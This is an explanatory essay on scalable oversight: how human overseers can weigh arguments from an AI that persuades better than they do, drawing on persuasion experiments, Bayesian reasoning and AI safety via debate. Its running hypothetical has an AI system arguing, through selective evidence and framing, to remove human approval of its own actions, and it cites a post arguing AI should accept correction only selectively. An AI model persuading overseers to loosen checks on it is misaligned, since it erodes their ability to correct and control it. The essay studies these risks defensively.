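# Human overseers judging arguments from a more persuasive AI

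## The overseer's problem

An overseer is a person with authority to approve, correct or restrict an AI system. Overseers can often check the system's work by running the code or looking up the reference. Checking gets harder when the system is better than they are at the task. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites a 2022 definition by Bowman and colleagues, who described it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. Part of the problem is that an overseer sometimes has to decide a question after the AI system has argued for one side better than the overseer could have.

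In a hypothetical case, a company lets the AI system it is developing run its research computers, and an engineer approves each change before it takes effect. The system sends the company a well-argued memo proposing to drop human approval for changes to the settings of the machines on which it runs experiments. It counts the hours engineers spend on these approvals, reviews the few requests they refused, and answers the objections a careful reader would raise, including two that nobody at the company had thought of. Five people have a week to decide.

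The system has a stake in the overseers' answer, since a yes leaves it with fewer checks on what it does. Even without a secret plan, it has learned to write what people approve of if training rewarded it for winning human raters' approval. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that the mistakes in such a system's work will cluster where human reviewers are least likely to catch them, even if the system doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

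The system also argues better than its five readers. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, in text conversations about British policy. The AI systems shifted people's views further than the debaters did. Those people were online survey participants, not engineers reading a memo at work, but the researchers list an AI system swaying the humans who audit it as one of the risks.

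The system has also read every log from every machine, while the five have read only a summary that the system wrote. They can ask it to explain itself, but Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that a model's explanation can be plausible without describing how the model reached its answer. Nobody in the room can look up whether dropping the approvals is safe. Refusing on principle could also be a mistake, because the memo may be right.

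A mild version of this has already happened in public. In 2026 someone published a forum post co-written with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. The post argues for giving AI systems more autonomy, so that they accept a correction only where their designers, if properly informed, would have intended it. It opens by disclosing the co-author and leaves readers to decide whether this implies motivated reasoning. A moderator later took the post off the forum's listings under a rule about text from language models, which is one way to handle the difficulty without weighing the argument. The five people with the memo could also decline to weigh its argument, but they would still have to decide about the approvals.

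### Moving people, and moving them toward the truth

Persuasiveness is how far an argument shifts what people believe or do, whether or not its conclusion is true. If an AI system is very persuasive, it doesn't follow that it misleads people, or that good arguments win because they are good. An experiment can measure how far the system moves people without measuring whether it moves them toward the truth.

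Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, measured both at once. They paid 888 people to take a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some took it alone, and the others chatted during the quiz with a persuader, either a human paid for success or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the correct answer or the wrong one. The quiz takers knew only that the advice "may or may not be helpful".

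Claude was clearly more persuasive than the human persuaders. Quiz takers chose the answer it argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for the humans. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Accuracy rose by 12.2 points to 82.4% when Claude argued for the correct answer, and fell by 15.1 points to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. The average of the two is about 68.8%, slightly below the score of people with no adviser. For the human persuaders the same average is 70.2%, so their good and bad advice cancelled out. The gap between 68.8% and 70.2% is too small to draw conclusions from, but Claude's greater persuasiveness did not make quiz takers more accurate overall.

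One can push the arithmetic a step further. Suppose the persuader takes the correct side with probability $q$. If people respond as they did in this experiment, the expected change in accuracy from listening to Claude, in percentage points, is

$$12.2\,q - 15.1\,(1-q),$$

which is positive only when $q$ is above roughly 0.55. That "if" carries some weight, because the quiz takers followed Claude toward wrong answers less often as the quiz went on, apparently having noticed that it was unreliable. Still, the formula shows where the difficulty lies for the five people with the memo. Whether they should let themselves be moved depends on $q$, the chance that a system making such a request is right, and the force of the writing does not by itself supply that number. (How much an argument should change their estimate depends on its likelihood ratio, meaning how much more probable that argument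 is if the claim is true than if it is false.)

The evidence so far suggests that overseers may not be able to tell a sound argument from a hollow one by intuition. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against, and people rated its arguments as stronger when it argued for the theory. However, very large changes of mind were more common among those whom the model argued out of the theory. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had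 lied or made things up. Conspiracy theories and party politics are very different from server settings, and experts may well do better in their own field, but that needs to be tested.

### Reasons and manipulation

A natural reply is that the five should accept good reasons and resist tricks. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) draw this line in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. Deception, the planting of false beliefs, is a special case of manipulation. If the system correctly reports how many requests the engineers refused, it gives a reason. If it dwells on a competitor's faster release schedule because it has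 learned that this makes the group nervous, it is manipulating them, even if everything it says about the competitor is true.

El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits while shaming the client about his body. A long memo can just as easily mix the two from one sentence to the next.

A deeper limit is that the line between manipulation and honest persuasion concerns how an argument works, not whether its conclusion is true. Honest reasons can mislead people when they are incomplete. El-Sayed and colleagues describe someone who hears good arguments for feeding a child a nutritious meal but cannot know that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. Manipulation can also lead people to a correct belief. An overseer who filtered out every manipulative passage would have a fairer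 memo but still would not know whether to grant the request.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, argue that people can be steered even when they reach the right verdict. Several different arguments may support the same correct conclusion, and the arguer chooses which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. Suppose that dropping approval is fine for this class of changes. The system could pick, among the adequate arguments for it, the one that also leaves the five thinking that approvals are mostly a waste of engineers' time. They would then be less likely to resist the next memo. Holland and colleagues derive their result from a mathematical model of debate, in which they count how much information about an unrelated question a debater can slip into a winning case. They did not test it on people.

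### Terms for the experiments

In experiments, whoever decides which answer to accept usually has no authority over anything, so "judge" is a more useful term than "overseer". A judge can be a person or a weaker AI model.

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and the judge picks one. For the memo, a second copy of the system would write the best case for keeping the approvals, and the five would read both. In a consultancy, a single AI system argues unopposed for one answer, right or wrong. For example, a chatbot might defend whichever of two quiz answers a coin flip gave it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a comparison for debate. It was meant to represent a worst case of the common training method that rewards a model according to human ratings of its answers. If raters can't tell true answers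 from false ones, the model learns only to sound truthful.

The memo resembles a consultancy, and Zhang and colleagues make the same comparison for anyone who has to decide whether to accept a single model's answer. The important difference is that the system chose its side, while the consultant in the standard experiment is assigned one by coin flip. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats "open" consultancy, in which the model picks the answer it defends, as the fairer baseline, because a model may argue weakly for an answer it would not otherwise endorse. The coin-flip version is still useful because it shows how judges perform when the arguer is wrong half the time, which is the case an overseer has to worry about.

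The arguer can have two kinds of advantage over the judge. With an information gap, it has seen facts that the judge has not, as when the system has read machine logs that the five have not. With a capability gap, it reasons or argues better even from the same facts, as when both sides have the same spreadsheet but only the system notices that one column counts some refusals twice. Real systems will often have both advantages, but experiments tend to isolate one. A protocol that closes an information gap by revealing facts to the judge may do little for a judge who can't follow the reasoning. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), which tests debate with an information gap, acknowledges that later models may have advantages over their supervisors beyond what they have read.

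The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers or false claims that a judge accepts. In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, people accepted the wrong answer about 46% of the time when Claude argued for it, compared with 35% when human persuaders did. A judge can bring this rate to zero by rejecting everything, so it means little without the share of true claims that the judge rejects. Zhang and colleagues set a target for each rate and note that every extra check adds a chance to catch a false claim but also a chance that a true one fails by accident.

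### Where the answer key comes from

Computing a false acceptance rate requires knowing which answers were wrong, so experimenters ask questions whose answers they know but the judge does not.

Michael and colleagues used fiction to create a knowledge gap between debaters and judges. They took reading-comprehension questions about science fiction stories averaging some 28,000 characters, and kept only those that most readers answered wrongly after 45 seconds with the story but every reader with unlimited time answered correctly. The answers agreed on by the readers with unlimited time served as the answer key. The debaters had the full story, while the judge saw only their arguments and the short verified quotations they chose to show. General knowledge was no help because the stories are made up. In 91% of debates, the judge's opening estimate was between 45% and 55%, which is close to chance.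 Most of the debaters were people, several of them from a university debate team, who stood in for more capable future AI systems.

Capability gaps are harder to create in an experiment than information gaps. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) varies the capability gap between the judging model and the arguing models as a separate factor. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had lay judges evaluate arguments by Claude Opus 4.5 on ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false. One pair concerns whether American policy on supersonic aviation in the 1970s restricted an existing market or supported exploratory research. The model received neither hidden text nor the right answer. It has presumably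 read far more about supersonic aircraft than the judges have, so some information gap remains. The researchers' evidence for the capability gap is the model's performance on public benchmarks, which they call a limited measure.

All these designs need an answer key, so they can only test questions whose answers somebody already knows. Even a careful design cannot include the overseer's hardest questions, which are beyond human reach.

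An engineer can check some of the memo's claims directly, for example by recounting the refused requests in an afternoon. But the decision rests on the claim that the system will behave acceptably without approval, which can't be checked this way. The company can test that claim by trying the change for a month if the system's actions are harmless, but not if the trial itself would be dangerous. Bowkis and colleagues make this point about alignment, the question of whether a system's aims match what its developers intend. A developer cannot safely put an advanced system where it could do serious harm to see what happens, so researchers measure stand-ins such as honesty tests and then judge how much these prove. Bowkis and colleagues call such judgements hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, meaning tasks that lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.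 Most sciences can tolerate flawed judgement because later results expose the mistakes, but here those results could come after the company has deployed the system.

Evidence about the overseer's position therefore comes from several kinds of work, each with limits. Theory can identify the conditions under which an honest arguer beats a dishonest one, but not whether tired people with a deadline meet them. Persuasion experiments measure how much people change their minds, often with thousands of participants, but those that ask for political opinions have no answer key, so they can't show whether people moved toward the truth. Studies of people checking a single AI system's work are closest to the memo case and can measure false acceptance directly, though in many of them the system isn't trying to win. Debate experiments with human judges isolate what an opponent adds, but they are slow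 and expensive, so many researchers use AI models as judges instead. Carro and colleagues collected 507 decisions from people and more than 75,000 from models. Debate improved people's accuracy but mostly failed to improve that of the weaker models, so results from one kind of judge may not hold for the other. Training experiments let the arguer learn from the judge's mistakes over many rounds, which a one-off conversation can't show.

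*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols like these in production.

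## What one skilled arguer's case is worth as evidence

Suppose one of the five engineers reads the memo and finds it convincing. Her new evidence is that this system wrote something that convinced her. How much that should count depends on what would have happened if the claim were false. If the system could have written an equally convincing memo for an unsafe change, her reaction is almost no evidence that this change is safe.

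Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when evidence comes in, puts a number on this. Let $H$ be the claim and $C$ the event that the argument convinces the reader. Then

$$\frac{P(H\mid C)}{P(\neg H\mid C)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}\times\frac{P(C\mid H)}{P(C\mid \neg H)}.$$

After an arguer convinces an overseer of a claim, the odds that the claim is true equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which here is the arguer's success rate when the claim is true divided by its success rate when the claim is false. Being convinced is therefore evidence for the claim only to the extent that the arguer would have been less likely to convince the overseer if the claim were false.

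### Two arguers, with invented numbers

The table uses invented success rates, for a reader who starts out giving the claim a 30% chance.

| Arguer | Convinces when right | Convinces when wrong | Likelihood ratio | Belief if convinced | Belief if unconvinced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60% | 20% | 3 | 56% | 18% |
| Strong | 95% | 80% | about 1.2 | 34% | 10% |
| Strong only when right | 95% | 20% | 4.75 | 67% | 3% |

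A 30% chance means odds of 3 to 7. Multiplying by the ordinary arguer's ratio of 3 gives odds of 9 to 7, or 56%. The strong arguer convinces readers far more often, but its success should move them only from 30% to 34%, because it also convinces them of 80% of false claims. The bottom row shows that skill alone doesn't make an arguer's case weak evidence.

A strong arguer's failure is stronger evidence than an ordinary arguer's. If a system this good can't make a convincing case, the reader's confidence should drop to 10%, compared with 18% after the same failure by the ordinary arguer. But with these numbers the strong arguer fails only about 15% of the time, so overseers would seldom get that evidence.

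The engineer should put the claim at 34% even though the memo feels decisive, much as a nurse would discount a thermometer that shows a fever in four out of five healthy patients. This is unnatural, and she also doesn't know the real rates. The direct way to estimate them is to have the system argue for claims known to be false, in front of similar readers, and count how often it wins. The quiz by Liu and colleagues is a rough version of this test. People ended up choosing Claude's answer about 82% of the time when it was right and 46% when it was wrong, a ratio of roughly 1.8, though those rates include people who would have chosen the same answer anyway.

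The ratio can also fall below 1, meaning that a case is more likely to convince people when its conclusion is false than when it is true. MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which deceptive AI explanations changed people's beliefs more often than honest ones did. Someone facing such an arguer should treat feeling convinced as a mild warning.

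The engineer also knows which side the system took. If it would ask for fewer checks only when having fewer is safe, the request is strong evidence of safety even before she reads the argument. If it would ask either way, the request has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is not evidence either way. The system gains from approval whether or not fewer checks are safe, so she can't assume it would have kept quiet if they were unsafe.

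In *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, Maynard (2026) suggests why readers might get these ratios wrong. A person who writes fluently about a hard subject usually knows it, because writing that way takes work. A language model produces the same polish whether the content is accurate or made up. Maynard calls such features "honest non-signals" because they are real but no longer indicate what they would in a person. People have learned to discount advertising because they know that boasting takes little effort and that the advertiser wants a sale. But a model's prose looks as if it took effort, and the model usually has no visible motive. This is a hypothesis, and Maynard allows that people may learn new habits of suspicion as AI becomes familiar. The engineer has an advantage over such readers because she knows what the memo's author stands to gain.

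### What a sceptical reader can learn from silence

The memo also contains facts, some of which the five can verify. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each worked out what a reader can infer from an interested party who can withhold facts but can't fake them, and their results are surprisingly encouraging.

Suppose sellers have certificates grading their products' quality from 1 to 10, and each can show the certificate or withhold it. If buyers assumed that silent sellers had average products, every seller with an above-average grade would show the certificate. The sellers still silent would then be worse than buyers had assumed, so buyers would lower their guess, and the best of the remaining sellers would want to disclose too. This repeats until only sellers with the lowest grade, who gain nothing by disclosing, stay silent. A buyer who assumes that a silent seller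 has the lowest grade therefore learns every product's quality, even though sellers disclose only out of self-interest.

An overseer can learn from what the system leaves out. If the memo gives error rates for nine of the company's ten computing clusters, the five should assume that the tenth cluster's rate is bad until the system shows otherwise. But they can infer this only if they know that a tenth cluster exists, that the system has its error rate, and that reporting it would have been easy.

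In another invented example, the company's logs contain five independent statistics on whether approvals prevent harm. Each has a 90% chance of favouring dropping the approvals if dropping them is safe, and a 30% chance if it isn't. An engineer who picks one statistic at random and finds it favourable has evidence with a ratio of 3. Now suppose the system looks through all five and reports one favourable result. It will almost certainly find one if dropping the approvals is safe, but it also has a $1-0.7^5$, or about 83%, chance of finding at least one if it isn't. The ratio is therefore about 1.2, the same as for the strong arguer in the table, even though the statistic in the memo is accurate.

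A reader who knew that there were five statistics, and that the system would have shown every favourable one, would infer that the other four had come out badly. One good result in five is about 800 times more likely if dropping the approvals is unsafe, so the same true statistic would count heavily against the request. Its weight as evidence depends on what the reader knows about the search. An engineer who knows nothing about the search is likely to use the ratio of 3, which is wrong in both cases. An opposing arguer could help by pointing out what the memo omits, if it has seen the same logs.

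### The prosecutor and the rational judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that an arguer with a stake in the outcome can get its way much more often than the facts warrant, even when the reader reasons perfectly and knows exactly how the arguer gathered its evidence.

In their example, a prosecutor and a judge both think a defendant is 30% likely to be guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers both kinds of mistake equally bad. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He designs the investigation by choosing which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, and he must by law report the full result. The judge knows how he designed it.

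The judge always acquits if there is no investigation and convicts 30% of the time if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones get the incriminating result. The judge knows that a defendant with that result has a 50% chance of being guilty, which leaves her indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and the model assumes that she then convicts. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that 70% are innocent.

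The judge makes no error of reasoning. Bayes's rule requires only that her belief in the defendant's guilt average out to the 30% she started with, and it does, because she ends at 50% in 60% of cases and at zero in the other 40%. Within that constraint, the prosecutor raises her belief just enough for her to convict in as many cases as possible.

The prosecutor's investigation doesn't make the judge more accurate. If she acquitted everyone, she would be right about 70 defendants in 100. With the investigation, she correctly convicts 30 guilty defendants and correctly acquits 40 innocent ones, which is again 70. She now convicts 30 innocent people instead of freeing 30 guilty ones, so her false acceptance rate rises from zero to 43%.

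Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that an arguer can gain in this way whenever the decision-maker wouldn't already do what the arguer wants and a small change in her beliefs wouldn't alter her decision. Overseers who refuse by default and need a good reason to change their minds meet both conditions.

A higher standard of proof helps limit the damage. In this example, the highest conviction rate the prosecutor can achieve is the starting probability of guilt divided by the judge's threshold, or 0.3/0.5 = 60%. If she convicted only at 90% certainty, he could get at most 33%, and the number of innocent people convicted per 100 defendants would fall from 30 to about three. An overseer should have a high threshold anyway if a wrong approval does far more harm than a wrong refusal.

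The memo is a harder case than the courtroom. The judge knows how the investigation was designed and the prosecutor can't hide its result, while the five engineers know neither how the system chose its evidence nor what it left out. They may also be unable to list the possibilities. *bayesian persuasion*, a forum discussion where an economist applies the model to persuasive AI, includes the objection that in most practical cases nobody could write down every possible state of the world. The model still supports having the engineers design the test themselves, since a judge who could order her own investigation would order a perfectly informative one.

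### How a novice can choose an expert

If the five can't assess the argument, they might assess the arguer. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked what could justify a novice's choice between two experts who disagree, when the novice can't follow their reasons. He considered five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, signs of bias and track records.

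Goldman thought that a novice can sometimes learn from an argument without understanding it. If one expert keeps answering the other's objections and the other has no reply, the novice has an indirect reason to favour the first. That reason is weak, because quickness in argument can be a matter of style. It is weaker still with the memo, because the system wrote both the objections and the replies.

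Agreement is evidence for a claim only when the people agreeing could have disagreed. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Their agreement adds no evidence, because they would have agreed with him whether he was right or wrong (a likelihood ratio of 1). An overseer who asks four more copies of the same model for a second opinion is in nearly the same position, because the copies share their training and probably the mistakes that came with it.

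An AI system's credentials would be things like benchmark results, which show that the system is capable, but nobody doubts that in the overseer's case. Evidence of bias clearly counts against the memo, because the system benefits if the overseer says yes.

That leaves track records, which Goldman found the most promising. A novice can't check an astronomer's calculations but can see whether a predicted eclipse happens. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues on similar grounds that some AI systems count as epistemic authorities, partly because of their demonstrated reliability. For the five engineers, a record of earlier memos whose predictions came true would be better evidence than this memo's writing, however good. But a record carries over only to similar questions. Being right about hardware faults a hundred times doesn't show that a system gives accurate advice about its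 own supervision, where it has a stake and where a wrong answer might go unnoticed for a long time.

### Refusing to update

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who proposed a fringe rewriting of ancient history, and finding him convincing. He then read the rebuttals and found them obviously right, until he read the replies to the rebuttals. He concluded that in this field he would find a false argument as convincing as a true one, so his being convinced was no evidence and he should keep his original view.

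In the terms used above, Alexander estimated his likelihood ratio at 1 and acted on it. He still trusted his own reasoning on most matters and kept this policy mainly for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knew little about. But if an AI system is skilled enough, overseers might be as unable to tell sound arguments from unsound ones as Alexander was when reading Velikovsky, and on every subject, including their own fields.

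In *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, Deller (2026) argues that people in general will face a similar problem. Deller expects AI to become far more persuasive than humans without becoming reliably truthful, which will undermine the warrant, or justification, of beliefs that people form through argument. Philosophers call this an undercutting defeater. It removes the support for a belief without giving a reason to think the belief is false, as a rebutting defeater would. For example, learning that a gauge is broken undercuts beliefs based on its readings.

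Deller's argument depends on how common misleading arguments are, whereas the standard sceptical argument, called Cartesian after Descartes, treats the mere possibility of error as enough for doubt. McKenna (2026) explains the reasoning in *Persuasive Capacity, Not Persuasive Power*. Developers can train a model to persuade because people can tell when something has persuaded them. Training for truth is harder because people often can't tell what is true. As a result, persuasive arguments for false or unsupported conclusions become common, and persuasiveness stops being a sign of quality. Deller compares this to testing diamonds by how well they conduct heat, which worked until manufacturers began mass-producing moissanite, a different stone that also passes the test.

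McKenna accepts the conclusion but thinks the analogy points to a different cause. Moissanite would always have passed the test, but the number of moissanites on the market grew. AI-written arguments could cause the same problem even if they are only about as persuasive as good human ones, so long as they are easy enough to produce that every side of every question has many of them and nobody has time to examine more than a few. McKenna adds that human intellectuals already argue well for incompatible conclusions, so many of their persuasive arguments must be bad. If that doesn't undercut everything people learn from intellectuals, it is probably because good arguments have been slow and laborious to produce.

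McKenna's version seems better for public debate because it doesn't depend on a forecast about super-persuasive systems. For five people reading a single memo, Deller's concern with persuasive power is more relevant. Quantity still matters to them, though less visibly, because the system could have drafted a thousand memos and sent only the most effective one.

McKenna (2025) is less worried about the individual reader in an earlier paper, *Sophistry on steroids?*, and sees nothing irrational in changing one's mind because an AI system gave good reasons. People can judge some arguments without knowing anything about the source, either because the argument rests on logic or because they already know the relevant facts. For other arguments, they have to rely on the source's credibility, and McKenna sees no general reason to trust AI systems less than people, who also lie and make mistakes.

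That conclusion depends on McKenna's decision to set aside bad actors and consider only systems that give genuine reasons. Overseers can't set aside the possibility that a system is untrustworthy, because part of their job is to find out whether it is. McKenna also observes that a chatbot will argue on request that eating meat is wrong, or that it is fine. When a system can argue either side, a good case for one side is poor evidence that the side is right.

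### Wrong in good faith

An AI system can persuade people of something false without having a hidden motive. Suppose a developer trains a system in moral philosophy by having professional philosophers grade its arguments. The system learns to write what philosophers find persuasive. If they share a blind spot, the training will reward arguments whose flaws they miss. The system could then sincerely recommend a mistaken view about, say, which beings matter morally, and persuade people to build laws and institutions around it.

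A sincere system won't deliberately pick the side that benefits it, so its choice of side is stronger evidence. But a sincere arguer who is wrong can be just as convincing as one who is right, so an overseer who has established only that the system means well still has to ask how often it would be mistaken. In engineering, failed tests eventually reveal mistakes, but moral philosophy has no agreed equivalent. Formal proof can show that a conclusion follows from its premises, but moral disputes are usually about the premises.

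### What distrust would cost

One objection to this discounting is that some of the arguments will be right. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that if people respond to persuasive AI by becoming more stubborn and sceptical about arguments in general, they will also dismiss new ideas that ought to change their plans, and will make much worse decisions as a result. For example, an overseer who ignores every argument from an AI system will also ignore its correct report of a flaw in the company's safety procedures.

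There is evidence that people would lose something by ignoring an AI's arguments. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human* found that conversations with an AI system lowered people's belief in conspiracy theories and other unfounded claims. The effect held when the researchers described the AI as an expert, implying that it was human. They take this to support the view that people were persuaded by the facts and evidence, not by any special attitude towards AI. Participants who had decided beforehand to ignore the chatbot would have kept their false beliefs.

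According to McKenna, Deller sees a dilemma: either people rely on their natural vigilance and accept persuasive AI arguments, or they become so vigilant that they reject the good ones too. That would follow if people could only raise or lower their vigilance toward everything at once. But an overseer can give little credit for how convincing an argument feels and full credit for whatever she can check.

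The engineer loses very little by ignoring the strong arguer's persuasiveness altogether, since it should have moved her only from 30% to 34%. She can learn much more from tests she picks herself. Suppose she picks three independent tests, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, and the memo's claim passes them all. The combined ratio is 27, which takes her from 30% to 92%. It hardly matters if the ideas for the tests came from the memo, provided that she decides which to run and sees every result. So an argument can help her decide what to investigate even if it deserves almost no weight as testimony. The two objections that nobody at the company had thought of are useful in the same way, since the five can investigate them whatever they think of the system's replies.

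This answers much of the objection but leaves an important part. Checking the memo's facts doesn't show whether they support its conclusion that the system will behave well without approval. And the ideas that would change people's plans the most, such as a new argument about what is morally valuable, may offer almost nothing to test. In those cases the overseer is back to Alexander's policy of not being moved by the argument, and she will sometimes fail to act on a true one. How bad that is depends largely on whether she can reconsider. The five engineers can keep the approvals for another six months, though this takes some working hours, and then read a better-supported memo. Where waiting is dangerous, refusing to be moved is also risky.

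## When two opposing arguers should favour the truth

Suppose the five engineers had a second copy of the system argue for keeping the approvals. They would be no better at following difficult arguments, but the second copy would win by finding mistakes in the memo. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems on such contests. Two systems take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. Only one system can win, so each gains by exposing the other's errors. Neither has to defend a falsehood, because the systems choose their own answers and may choose the same one.

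"AI Safety via Debate" gives an informal example in which Alice and Bob advise someone on where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge sees only this one line of objections and answers, not a full list of the two places' merits. That line is good evidence about the whole list if each side made its best reply at every turn. Alice can't switch to Hawaii halfway through, because that would concede that Bali beats Alaska, and she would lose.

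### How a large dispute becomes a small one

Irving and colleagues also give a more exact example about counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The judge has time to test only one number. Whenever Bob disputes a count, Alice has to give a count for each half of the range, and Bob has to say which half she got wrong.

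| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Alice's counts for the halves | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 | 1 for 15, 0 for 16 | 15 |

The judge finds that 15 is 3 times 5, so Bob wins. Alice could have put the error elsewhere, but the counts for the two halves have to add up to her total, so if the total is false, at least one of those counts is too. If her total had been right, she could have given the right count at every step, and Bob would have ended up disputing a true claim. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a dispute about a million numbers takes about 20 rounds. The engineers could use the same method on a claim that 900 of 1,000 refused requests were harmless. After about ten rounds, they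 would have a single request to examine.

Bob wins because he can count the primes in each half himself. For a very large range he would need enormous computing power, and the theorem behind debate assumes that he has it.

### What the theorem promises

Computer scientists treat a task as feasible if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. They call this polynomial time. Suppose the judge can manage only feasible tasks, and write $H(q,x)=1$ when she accepts the statement $x$ about the question $q$. A single arguer can help her with any question whose solution is easy to check once somebody has found it, as with a sudoku. These questions ask whether some $x$ exists for which $H(q,x)=1$, and they form the class NP. An opponent who can answer $x$ with an objection extends her reach, and further turns extend it more:

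$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\,\forall x_3\cdots\; H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,x_3,\ldots)=1.$$

This means Alice has an opening statement that leaves her an answer to whatever Bob replies, and so on until the judge sides with her. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, formulas like this cover all of PSPACE, the class of questions a computer could settle with a feasible amount of memory, however long it ran. So if both sides play optimally, a polynomial-time judge can decide any question in PSPACE. Researchers widely believe, but have not proved, that PSPACE is larger than NP.

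The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power who always make their best move. The judge is an algorithm chosen to suit the problem, and it never misapplies its rule. If a question involves more data than the judge can read, the debaters can reveal parts of the data but can't fake them. Go fits these conditions well, since a novice can tell who won by counting the score. However, *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* concedes that few problems take the form of a two-player game. Irving and colleagues call their result an analogy and don't expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE.

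For real systems and human judges, the proposal rests on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting. In their toy version, two programs argued over which handwritten digit a hidden image showed, each revealing three pixels to an image classifier that acted as the judge. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when shown six random pixels, and 88.9% of the time after a debate between an honest program and a liar that had committed to one false digit in advance. Accuracy was 74.4% when the liar could change its answer.

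### The economists' version

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), written with the economist John Roberts, Paul Milgrom returned to parties who can withhold facts but not fake them. This time the decision-maker may take whatever she hears at face value, so a single party can easily mislead her. With several parties, she decides as well as if she knew everything if, whenever she is about to choose wrongly, at least one of them prefers the right choice and can show her what she is missing.

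In the company logs example, an opponent arguing to keep the approvals would report the four statistics the system left out, so even an engineer who hadn't thought to ask how many there were would see them all.

Competition between two arguers is not enough to favour the truth if both benefit from the same wrong decision. Two suppliers bidding for a company's order will point out each other's faults, but neither will mention that the company doesn't need the product.

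### Where refuting a lie gets hard

A judge can spoil a debate through belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion seems true. She may also be unable to follow the dispute. Irving and colleagues imagine a debater, Alice, claiming that the first mistake in a proof thousands of pages long is in Lemma 23.8. The debaters would have to narrow the dispute to an inference so simple that the judge could check its logic without knowing what its terms mean. Irving and colleagues expect this to leave readers uneasy, and they don't claim to know that people can check logic this way.

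In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute describe a related trick, in which an arguer gives a word different meanings in different parts of an argument. For example, a memo might use "harmless" first to mean that a change caused no outage, and later that it carried no risk. Each part can seem sound to a judge who sees it alone.

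Debate, at least in its original form, also handles forecasts badly. Suppose Alice describes, month by month, what would happen if the company dropped the approvals. She can choose a story in which every step is plausible but the ending is extremely unlikely. Bob can't point to a false step because there isn't one. He could tell an equally plausible story that ends badly, but Irving and colleagues note that a dishonest debater could also use a counter-story to discredit one that is representative of what would happen.

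Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a more general problem in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020), after running debates between people. An obfuscated argument has a flaw that neither the judge nor an honest opponent can locate, even if the opponent knows the conclusion is false.

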